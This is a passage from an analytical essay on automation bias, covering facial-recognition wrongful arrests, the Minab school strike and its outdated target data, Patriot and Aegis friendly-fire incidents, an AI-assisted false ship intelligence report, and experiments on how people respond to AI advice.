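| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels moved the average rating by 0.39 points. Near the middle of the scale, the effect was a full step, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". Labels from a computer and from a person had nearly the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's.

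Howard and colleagues found that the labels changed how much resemblance people required before they called two faces the same, with no significant loss in their ability to tell faces apart. Telling an analyst to look harder may therefore not remove the bias. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed an algorithm's labels even when told to ignore them.

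This study used planted errors, clear photographs and untrained volunteers, and the effect could be larger with poor images. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) compared faces with and without masks and found that the algorithm's decision influenced people more when masks hid part of the face. This is evidence that people rely more on an aid when the input is harder to read, and it is more direct than the evidence from the medical experiments.

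A machine's answer can also help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance* describes experiments in which labels based on a real program's scores made people more accurate than they were unaided. But in a police search, the detective does not know whether the culprit is in the database.

### The terms of the 2024 settlement

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets out the other terms, which the court can enforce for four years. They include these rules:

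- Police may search only with still images, and only when investigating a violent crime such as robbery or homicide, or a first-degree home invasion. Examiners must reject unsuitable images.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead. The paperwork must disclose the image's defects and list how many other photos of the same person are in the database, with their dates.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence independent of the search links the suspect to the crime.
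- Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up. The officer who runs it must not know which photo shows the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about the search.
- Police may not arrest someone, or request a warrant, on the strength of a match and a line-up alone. They need further independent evidence and the written approval of two commanders.

The city also had to audit the arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads from February 2017 to August 2023 and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

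The requirement for evidence before a line-up is probably the most important, because it prevents a resemblance from counting twice, first in the search and again when a witness picks the photo. Another rule bars images "derived from facial recognition" from line-ups, but this may achieve less, because a lookalike still resembles the culprit in a different photo. The line-up that included Williams already used a different photo of him from the one the search returned. The rule about listing other photos is also useful, since it would have drawn attention to his current license photo, which did not match.

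### Arrests since then

In August 2024, Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT* reported that false matches had led to seven known wrongful arrests in the United States, six of them of Black people. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists more, including arrests in New York in April 2025, Tennessee in July 2025 and Orlando in August 2025.

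Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody has a reliable total of searches or arrests to divide by. The ACLU of Massachusetts does cite police figures of nearly 3,000 arrests in New York alone. The counts may also miss people who never learn that a search led to their arrest, and part of the increase may come from older cases that took time to emerge.

The Tennessee case led to the longest detention described here. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained the warrant. Lipps spent six months in jail and is suing for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police had no evidence to corroborate the match (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*,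 2026). The police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells facial recognition software.

In June 2026, Robert Dillon sued several Florida police agencies over his 2024 arrest (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). He lives more than 300 miles from the city where the crime took place and says he had never been there. AI Directory, a website that summarizes AI news, reports that the facial recognition software gave a "93 percent match". Dillon argues in his lawsuit that this score is the software's measure of how similar the images are, not the probability that they show the same person. An officer who read it as a probability would think there was only a 7 percent chance of a mistake.

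### Do rules about further evidence work?

Police departments defend facial recognition as a source of leads, and leads can be useful even if most are wrong. Detroit's investigation had produced nothing in the five months before the search. If Craig's guess of a 96% misidentification rate were right, detectives would have to rule out 24 innocent people for every culprit they found. Doing so may be worthwhile in a murder case if an alibi or phone records can quickly clear each of them. It is harder to justify for a theft of watches worth $3,800, and relying on these leads is dangerous if the check tends to confirm whoever the software suggests.

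Warnings alone have not worked well. The report on Williams stated that it was not probable cause for an arrest. The complaint alleges that Detroit adopted procedures for facial recognition in April 2019, before the line-up, and had banned searches for nonviolent thefts by the time of the arrest, but did not apply the new rules to existing leads. The police department says, in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement*, that only general policies were in force at the time of the arrest. The two accounts disagree about whether specific rules failed or did not yet exist, but in both, the printed warning did not prevent the arrest.

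A rule that requires only "further investigation" is too vague, because a line-up appears to satisfy it. The ACLU of Florida reports that Detroit police obtained warrants for Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff by combining a false match with a line-up. Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that such extra steps can make an unreliable result worse. A rule therefore has to specify evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face, such as phone location, DNA or a license plate.

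Detroit's stricter rules may be working. The ACLU of Georgia's list includes no arrest by Detroit police after Woodruff's in February 2023, but several elsewhere. However, known cases were rare in Detroit even before the change, so a gap of two and a half years could be chance. The city also limited the crimes for which police may run a search, which would reduce mistakes even if detectives checked their leads no better than before.

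A department can also have a sound rule that its officers do not follow. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his lawsuit, the department allowed facial recognition only as a source of leads. In November 2026, a federal judge let his case against the detective proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge has not decided whether the allegations are true, but refused to give the detective immunity at this stage. The threat of personal liability may make other detectives more careful, though accountability had little effect on the airline pilots in the simulator.

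## The Minab school strike and an outdated target database

US officers preparing to bomb Iran in February 2026 had thousands of target records to update and too little time to finish, unlike the Detroit police, who had months to check their facial recognition match before they arrested Robert Williams. The US strikes hit a primary school in the town of Minab. The building had once been part of a naval base, and the target database apparently still listed it as a military site.

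### The strike and the number of dead

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of Saturday, February 28, a school day there. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school phoned parents and asked them to pick up their children, but many children were still waiting when the missiles hit. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war, quotes a teacher who said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

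Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. AP (2026) gave the group's full range for the death toll as 157 to 168. In April the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final toll of 156, including 120 students and a fetus, down from an earlier official figure of 168.

Other figures are higher. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, according to Reuters (2026). In March, the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* cited Iranian state media for a total of at least 175. In July, Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cited state media for 168 children and 14 adults. AP describes 168 as state media's figure for all the dead, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

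The best-supported death toll is about 157. Airwars matched the names to independent sources, and the prosecutor had no obvious reason to understate the toll, since Iranian authorities were using the deaths as propaganda.

### What the US government has acknowledged

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of a September Bloomberg report. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake might have caused the strike, but said he doubted there could be "a conclusive report". Israel denies any part in the strike.

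Evidence independent of unnamed officials supports the case that the missiles were American. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school that day, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* noted that a map of US strikes that the Pentagon showed reporters on March 4 marked Minab's location.

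The explanation of the mistake relies on unnamed officials. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times that Central Command officers had created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, which labeled the school building as a military target. Two sources also told Reuters that the intelligence was out of date. In the Post's account, one person said the record called the building a factory. Another knew only that an arms depot in the same area was a target and could not rule out a stray missile. That looks unlikely, because NPR (2026) reported that the school was one of several buildings hit in a precision strike on the compound.

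The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry into how the mistake happened. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by September 22, according to The Yeshiva World. By contrast, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

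CNN's sources also said that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry took the place of that stage. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed while US forces were still striking Iran, so most of the people choosing new targets could not learn from the details of the mistake.

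### How a school stayed on the target list

The DIA's database holds thousands of potential targets. Each target has an identification number and an organization responsible for keeping its entry current. For the Minab site, that was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person who explained the process to the Post. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Several offices could therefore have caught the error, but each could have assumed that another had checked the entry.

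The fullest account of the database problems comes from a CNN report of July 2026 based on three unnamed sources, which Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* describes in detail. Together with satellite images that news organizations examined, it gives this history:

| Date | What happened at the site or in the records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base stand in one compound | Harici |
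| 2015–2016 | A wall goes up between them, and the school gets its own entrances | The Washington Post |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth | The Washington Post |
| About 2019 | A US analyst identifies the building as a school | AP |
| December 2025 | Satellite images show dozens of children in the schoolyard | Harici |
| February 2026 | The target record still holds information more than ten years old | Harici |

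The input was stale, in the terms of the first section. The building had been part of the base, though it is not clear exactly when the school opened there. Correct information was easy to find. The school had a website and had been online for years, and its outside walls were painted blue and pink.

The military had the correct information. The US official who told AP about the analyst's discovery said that word of it did not spread far enough among staffs and agencies. CNN's sources described an analyst who noted changes at the site in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. This was probably the same discovery, though the two accounts do not establish that. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), also summarizing CNN, attributes the discovery to a surveillance tool and does not mention an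 analyst. In each version, an analyst or a tool detected the changes, but the database entry stayed the same.

The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and places of worship, which could have protected the school. But Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that had been updating them, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. An officer who found no school on an incomplete list would have had little evidence that there was no school at the site. The doctor in the first section has the same problem when no kidney alert appears because the software never received a test result.

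### The warnings

Official targeting data still depended on a database from the 1980s called MIDB, which people update by hand. MARS, a newer system with AI features, was years behind schedule. CNN's sources said that both systems marked information that needed updating before use, and that a senior officer had to approve each target before it went on a strike list.

Analysts could not update every record before the war. They started with moving targets, which US forces were likely to strike first, and with sites that posed an immediate threat to those forces. Fixed buildings were a lower priority, so nobody updated the entry for the facility beside the school. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA for years, according to The New York Times.

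Senior commanders then "bypassed warnings" that the intelligence was badly out of date, according to CNN, as quoted by Common Dreams. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. No official has publicly confirmed this account. Central Command declined to comment, citing the investigation.

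As the sources described them, the warnings were about the age of the information and did not identify the building as a school. A commander who saw a warning would have known that the entry was unreliable, but would have had to order a check to find out whether it was wrong.

### What Maven does, and what is known of its part

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from surveillance, sensors, logistics and intelligence reports. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it replaces eight or nine separate systems, so a commander can use one screen to identify a target and choose the forces to strike it. The Post reported that during planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. The US version ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times reported that Claude does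 not create targets directly but works with Maven to find points of interest for intelligence officers.

Maven therefore had a large role in the campaign, but no public evidence shows that it proposed the school as a target. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was among them. A former senior defense official thought the site was probably already on a list, because the United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades. It is unclear whether Maven displayed the databases' warnings. If it showed the target without the age of the record, its users lacked a clue that the older systems provided.

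Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment for the Post's article in March. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data software were to blame, and that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. Outsiders cannot test that conclusion while the findings remain secret. The conclusion also does not explain how the software handled bad data, since a program can work as designed and still pass on a false label.

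### Did people defer to a machine?

On one reading, the Minab strike was a case of automation bias, in which officers accepted a target list because software had assembled it. The Post reported that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, the twelfth day of the war. Officers working at that speed had strong reason to rely on the software.

But the reported behavior does not fit this reading well. CNN's sources gave speed as the motive, and a commander can skip a check to save time without believing the list is right. The warnings were also automated, so commanders who trusted machines too readily should have heeded them. Instead, they overrode correct alerts, which is closer to under-reliance.

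Evidence that someone assumed a target's data had already been checked because the target was in Maven would support the charge of automation bias. The inquiry's interviews with service members may contain such evidence.

On the other reading, haste, staff cuts and poor records caused the strike, and would have misled planners even without AI. A similar error occurred in 1999, when the CIA, relying partly on outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were "spread thin". In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the Iran campaign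 also blame humans for the Minab strike.

The evidence that staff cuts contributed is more mixed. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's team of specialists in civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to CNN's sources. He also shrank the office where Bryant worked, which stopped its updates to the no-strike lists. One former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of such changes. But the site had changed about nine years before Hegseth took office, and an analyst had apparently noticed by 2019. The cuts therefore cannot explain why the entry became outdated or stayed that way for so long, though they may have removed a last chance to catch the mistake.

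The second reading explains more of the known facts. A planner with paper files and the same DIA entry would have seen the same false label. A correct entry would presumably have kept the school off the list, so by the test in the first section the fault lies in the input. The entry's history supports the officials who blame human error, though some of them may want to protect a system that the military is expanding.

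AI could still have contributed by speeding up planning. Two people familiar with its use told the Post that Maven and Claude had turned battle planning that once took weeks into real-time operations. Suppose analysts can re-check 400 targets a day. If software lets planners go from proposing 400 targets a day to proposing 1,000, then 600 go unchecked each day, even if the software makes no mistakes. An organization that chooses targets faster therefore has to verify them faster or accept checking a smaller share.

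Cooper said in March that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot. That rule offers little protection if the people deciding have no time to check. Witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Why a warning might not be enough

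Earlier sections described aids that did not show users the condition of their data. The Allegheny hotline's workers, for example, did not know that false zeros had distorted the scores they used. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders did have information about the condition of their data, but it did not change what they did.

One reason may be that any single warning was probably harmless to ignore. Suppose that 1,000 targets carry a warning about old data, and that each has a 0.2% chance of now being a school, a clinic or something similar. Dismissing one warning will almost certainly do no harm, but if officers dismiss all 1,000 and the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one such building is about 86%. The decision to skip the checks therefore has to be judged by the risk across the whole list.

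The checks would also have taken time. If each takes an analyst three hours, 50 analysts working 12-hour days would need five days for the 1,000 targets. Preventing a strike that kills over 150 people easily justifies that delay under the rule in the section on flight simulators (check when *pqL* > *c*). But a commander with a fixed start date cannot wait five more days, and must either strike without checking or take unchecked targets off the first day's list.

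Buildings would have been easier to take off the target list than most targets, because they cannot move. Equipment and people inside can leave, so delaying a strike has some military disadvantage, but usually less than for a mobile missile launcher. The analysts' decision to give fixed sites low priority for updating made sense if those sites were also going to be struck late, but the Minab compound was struck on the first day.

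Under one stricter rule, software could block an entry from a strike list unless someone had re-checked it within the past year. A senior officer already had to approve each target in the system used at Minab, but the people with the power to approve were under the same pressure to produce targets quickly. Exceptions to the stricter rule would therefore need approval from someone whose job does not depend on the number of targets.

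The warnings may also matter legally. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Feasibility depends partly on the time available, so officers could argue that they had no time. That defense would be weaker if they had seen a warning. It would also be weaker because the United States and Israel started the war and so had some control over how much time was available.

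### Changes to targeting since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more intelligence from public sources to show civilian activity near targets. It has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before commanders authorize a strike.

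Whether the AI re-check is independent depends on its sources. If it compares one military database with another that copied the same entry, the two will agree and the error will look confirmed, as in the common-cause errors of the first section. Public sources can avoid this problem. At Minab, the school's website and the play area visible on Google Earth were independent of the DIA's record, and either could have exposed the mistake. Recent satellite images would also be independent, provided that the software analyzes the building itself and does not start from the label. This condition calls for care because, in Liu and Gao's experiments with code analysis, language models often repeated a false assurance that they could have refuted by checking the code.

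Many small schools and clinics have no website, though, so finding nothing online is weak evidence that a building is military. An enemy could also post false information to protect a real base. No published test shows how often the new checks catch an outdated record, or how many valid targets they flag by mistake.

Two of the weaknesses that CNN's sources described could also remain after the changes. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases on its own. If it identifies a building as a school and nobody updates the official entry, that information could remain as isolated as the earlier analyst's note. A hurried commander may also be able to bypass a flag from Maven, as with other warnings, unless the new procedures for refreshing targets make the check compulsory.

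## Identifying ships and aircraft from ambiguous data

At Minab, officers could have seen from a recent satellite image that their target record was wrong, but an air-defense crew often has no image. The crew sees an approaching object as a moving point on the radar and has to work out from its speed, course and signals whether it is a friendly aircraft, an enemy aircraft or a missile. Intelligence analysts have a similar problem when they try to identify a ship's cargo from documents and intercepted messages.

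### How Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it treats as threats. It identifies an object by its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot missile systems during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

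In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because the aircraft's flight path fitted the programmed criteria. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what looked like a missile coming towards them. The Patriot system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

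The IFF reply was what the first section calls missing input, and the crew took its absence as a sign of danger. That sign is weaker when more friendly aircraft are flying. Suppose a battery tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile missile, and 1% of the aircraft fail to answer. There are then ten silent aircraft for every silent missile. Suppose also that the computer's criteria for a missile's flight path fit one friendly aircraft in 20, whether or not its transponder works. A third of the silent objects it classifies as missiles would then be friendly aircraft. Narrower criteria that fit only one in 200 would cut that share to about one in 21.

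The criteria programmed into the Patriot covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have had. The US Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and concluded that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission.

### Different rules for similar machines

The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, works much like the Patriot. Both can leave more or less of the work to the computer.

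| Level of automation | Who identifies the object | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | The crew | The crew |
| Automatic identification | The computer | The crew |
| Semi-automatic engagement | The computer, which also picks out the threats | The crew |
| Automatic engagement | The computer | The computer, unless a person stops it |

The Army and the Navy used these options differently. According to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, because a crew has very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics of the Army's training said it relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgment. On an Aegis ship, several sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might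 not be working properly and advised them to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact.

In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the launch against a wrongly identified object. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who blamed the crews' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". This criticism seems harsh for the crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace, which might have exposed the error. Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias as requiring contrary evidence and a reasonable chance to consult it, and this crew had little of either. The Army had more choice because it set the default mode and designed the training.

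In July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

Lauren Kahn has co-written two accounts of this mistake, and they differ on how the crew treated the system's output. In the 2024 paper, the crew did not seem to recognize what the system showed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the crew rejected the output. Rejecting correct output would be under-reliance, and more trust in the machine might have prevented the mistake. If the crew instead misread the display under stress, they may have believed they were following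 it, and the error would resemble the "looking-but-not-seeing" that Manzey and colleagues observed in their simulator.

These accidents are not enough to judge which service had the better practice, because they happened 15 years apart in different kinds of fighting. Comparing error rates would also require knowing how many aircraft each system tracked without incident. The Navy's manual taught sailors to doubt the IFF equipment, but it also included the rule that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew following that rule could also have fired on the Tornado.

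### A false report about a Chinese ship

The analyst in a more recent case was probably under less time pressure. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military. The analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot, and it identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case on CNN on September 18, 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

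The US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of an AI mistake. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN about plans to intercept the ship, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation before anyone acted at sea, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

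In one source's opinion, the report "almost started a war". A boarding might have led only to a diplomatic crisis, but the risk was serious enough that someone should have checked the evidence before aircraft took off.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the fullest summary of what the analyst did. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write up this conclusion in the military's usual report format.

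Officials found the error when they examined the report more closely, just before the planned operation. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN's account does not explain what prompted them to look or what evidence settled the matter. Several facts about the analysis are also missing:

- what the ship was really carrying, which CNN could not determine
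- which chatbot the analyst used and how the analyst worded the question
- whether the chatbot expressed any doubt
- whether the analyst compared its answer with the manifest.

Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the input or the model was at fault. Many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps, have both civilian and nuclear uses. If the manifest listed such an item, the input was ambiguous and the chatbot produced the alarming interpretation. The model was at fault if the manifest listed ordinary cargo and the chatbot fabricated the rest. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, which assumes the second explanation.

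*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes the incident as apparently a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, because the officials' closer look shows that evidence against the report was available to someone. But we don't know whether the analyst had that evidence or tried to check. The commanders who prepared the interception may not have known that a machine was involved, in which case they were trusting a colleague.

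People caught the error before it did any harm, which could be seen as a success. However, CNN's sources said that comparable mistakes had happened before, and the military has no common standard for verifying information from AI. Mistakes that nobody catches are also much less likely to reach the press. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that in September three senior Democratic senators asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate this incident and the Minab strike.

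### How a report loses its doubts

The false report was formatted like any other intelligence report, which apparently made the chatbot's answer look like conventional analysis. The format probably mattered because most people who receive a report never see the evidence behind it.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a manifest belongs to the ship's current voyage. If it does, there is a 70% chance that the chatbot has correctly identified an item on it as a special type of pump. If that is also right, there is a 50% chance that the pump is for a weapons program rather than a factory. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%.

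An analyst writes that a ship "may be carrying" a pump that "could be" for a weapons program. An officer summarizing the report treats the manifest as accurate and the pump as on board, and keeps only the doubt about what the pump is for, so the next reader puts the chance that it is for a weapons program at 50%. Someone then shortens this to "ship carrying nuclear components" to fit one line on a briefing slide. Nobody has lied, and each person may have thought that the missing detail was unimportant or that the next reader could ask for it.

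The commander can't infer the 32% from the slide, because the same line could have come from an inspector's photograph of the cargo or from a guess. Even a commander who knows that summaries tend to leave out doubts can't tell how much doubt there was in this case. Asking other headquarters may make things worse. If they have read the same report, they will agree with it, and a shared error will look like confirmation. Somebody has to go back to the original evidence to find out how uncertain the claim was.

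Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to report uncertainty about their sources. She said AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from. This is a judgment from experience, not a measurement, but the ship case gives a reason to take it seriously. An analyst who writes a report by hand has to decide how to word each claim and may hesitate over a weak one. Software that rewrites rough notes in a standard style removes that chance to doubt, and can also remove clumsy or tentative wording that might have made a reader suspicious.

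The Patriot's display had the same effect within seconds. The computer combined an ambiguous flight path with a missing IFF reply and showed the crew a symbol for a missile. A symbol that distinguished "no reply" from "confirmed hostile" would have shown the crew some of this uncertainty. A reliability display like those for combat identification in the earlier section on weather and sensor data would have done so too, if it showed the reliability of this kind of track rather than an average over all tracks.

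The equivalent for written reports is to give each claim a source and a confidence level, and to mark any claim that AI produced. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles already require military AI systems to be traceable. A commander who could have opened the manifest from the report might have found the error before the aircraft took off.

### What makes people change an identification

Accidents like these have no comparison group, so researchers have also run experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practiced five times with feedback and no time limit, then identified ten more aircraft with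 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the last five pictures, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

After most identifications, participants received a second opinion and could change their answer. The opinion came from either a human analyst or an AI, which had supposedly either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether it was right. People changed their answers 23% of the time on average, and several things affected that rate:

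- **Difficulty.** People switched 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. That is reasonable, because a hidden feature makes one's own judgment less reliable. But the harder rounds always came last, so fatigue or growing familiarity with the aid may have contributed.
- **Described competence.** People switched more often for a well-tested aid. A well-tested human was the most persuasive, but people preferred a half-tested AI to a half-tested human. Participants with a perfect practice score switched about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing, while those with low scores hardly distinguished between the two.
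- **Background in AI.** Among people who got advice from an AI, the estimated rate of switching was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the last result as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall, because few participants had much background in AI. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

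Switching to the AI's advice was also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches by those with the least AI background corrected an error, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that people who know more about AI choose better when to follow its advice, which matters more than how often they follow it.

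Most participants could barely do the task, which is a problem for the whole experiment because they had little evidence of their own to weigh against the aid's advice. Their practice scores averaged 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would have averaged 2.5.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

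| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested aid | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from an aid still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
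| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI. They are about twice the unadjusted figures, mainly because they exclude the rounds in which the AI was right. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

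Unlike the public, cadets also considered how thoroughly the aid had been tested. This habit would be useful in real work, but it could not help them here because a "well-tested" aid was wrong as often as any other.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Their numbers do not support this. The public's figure for rejecting correct advice, 45.1%, is 718 out of 1,592 rounds. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce only about 1,560 easier rounds with advice. The 1,592 rounds therefore seem to include some in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and keeping a correct answer when the AI agrees with it is not rejecting advice.

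The same problem affects the figures for wrong advice, but here it probably makes the cadets' advantage look smaller than it was. Wrong advice can mislead only people who were right to begin with. If the cadets did as well in the test as in practice, they were right more often.

### What training can do

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decisions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that this training may explain the result, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Other explanations are also plausible. The public respondents came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets took it three years later. West Point also selects its students, and those who volunteered may have taken the task more seriously than paid survey participants did.

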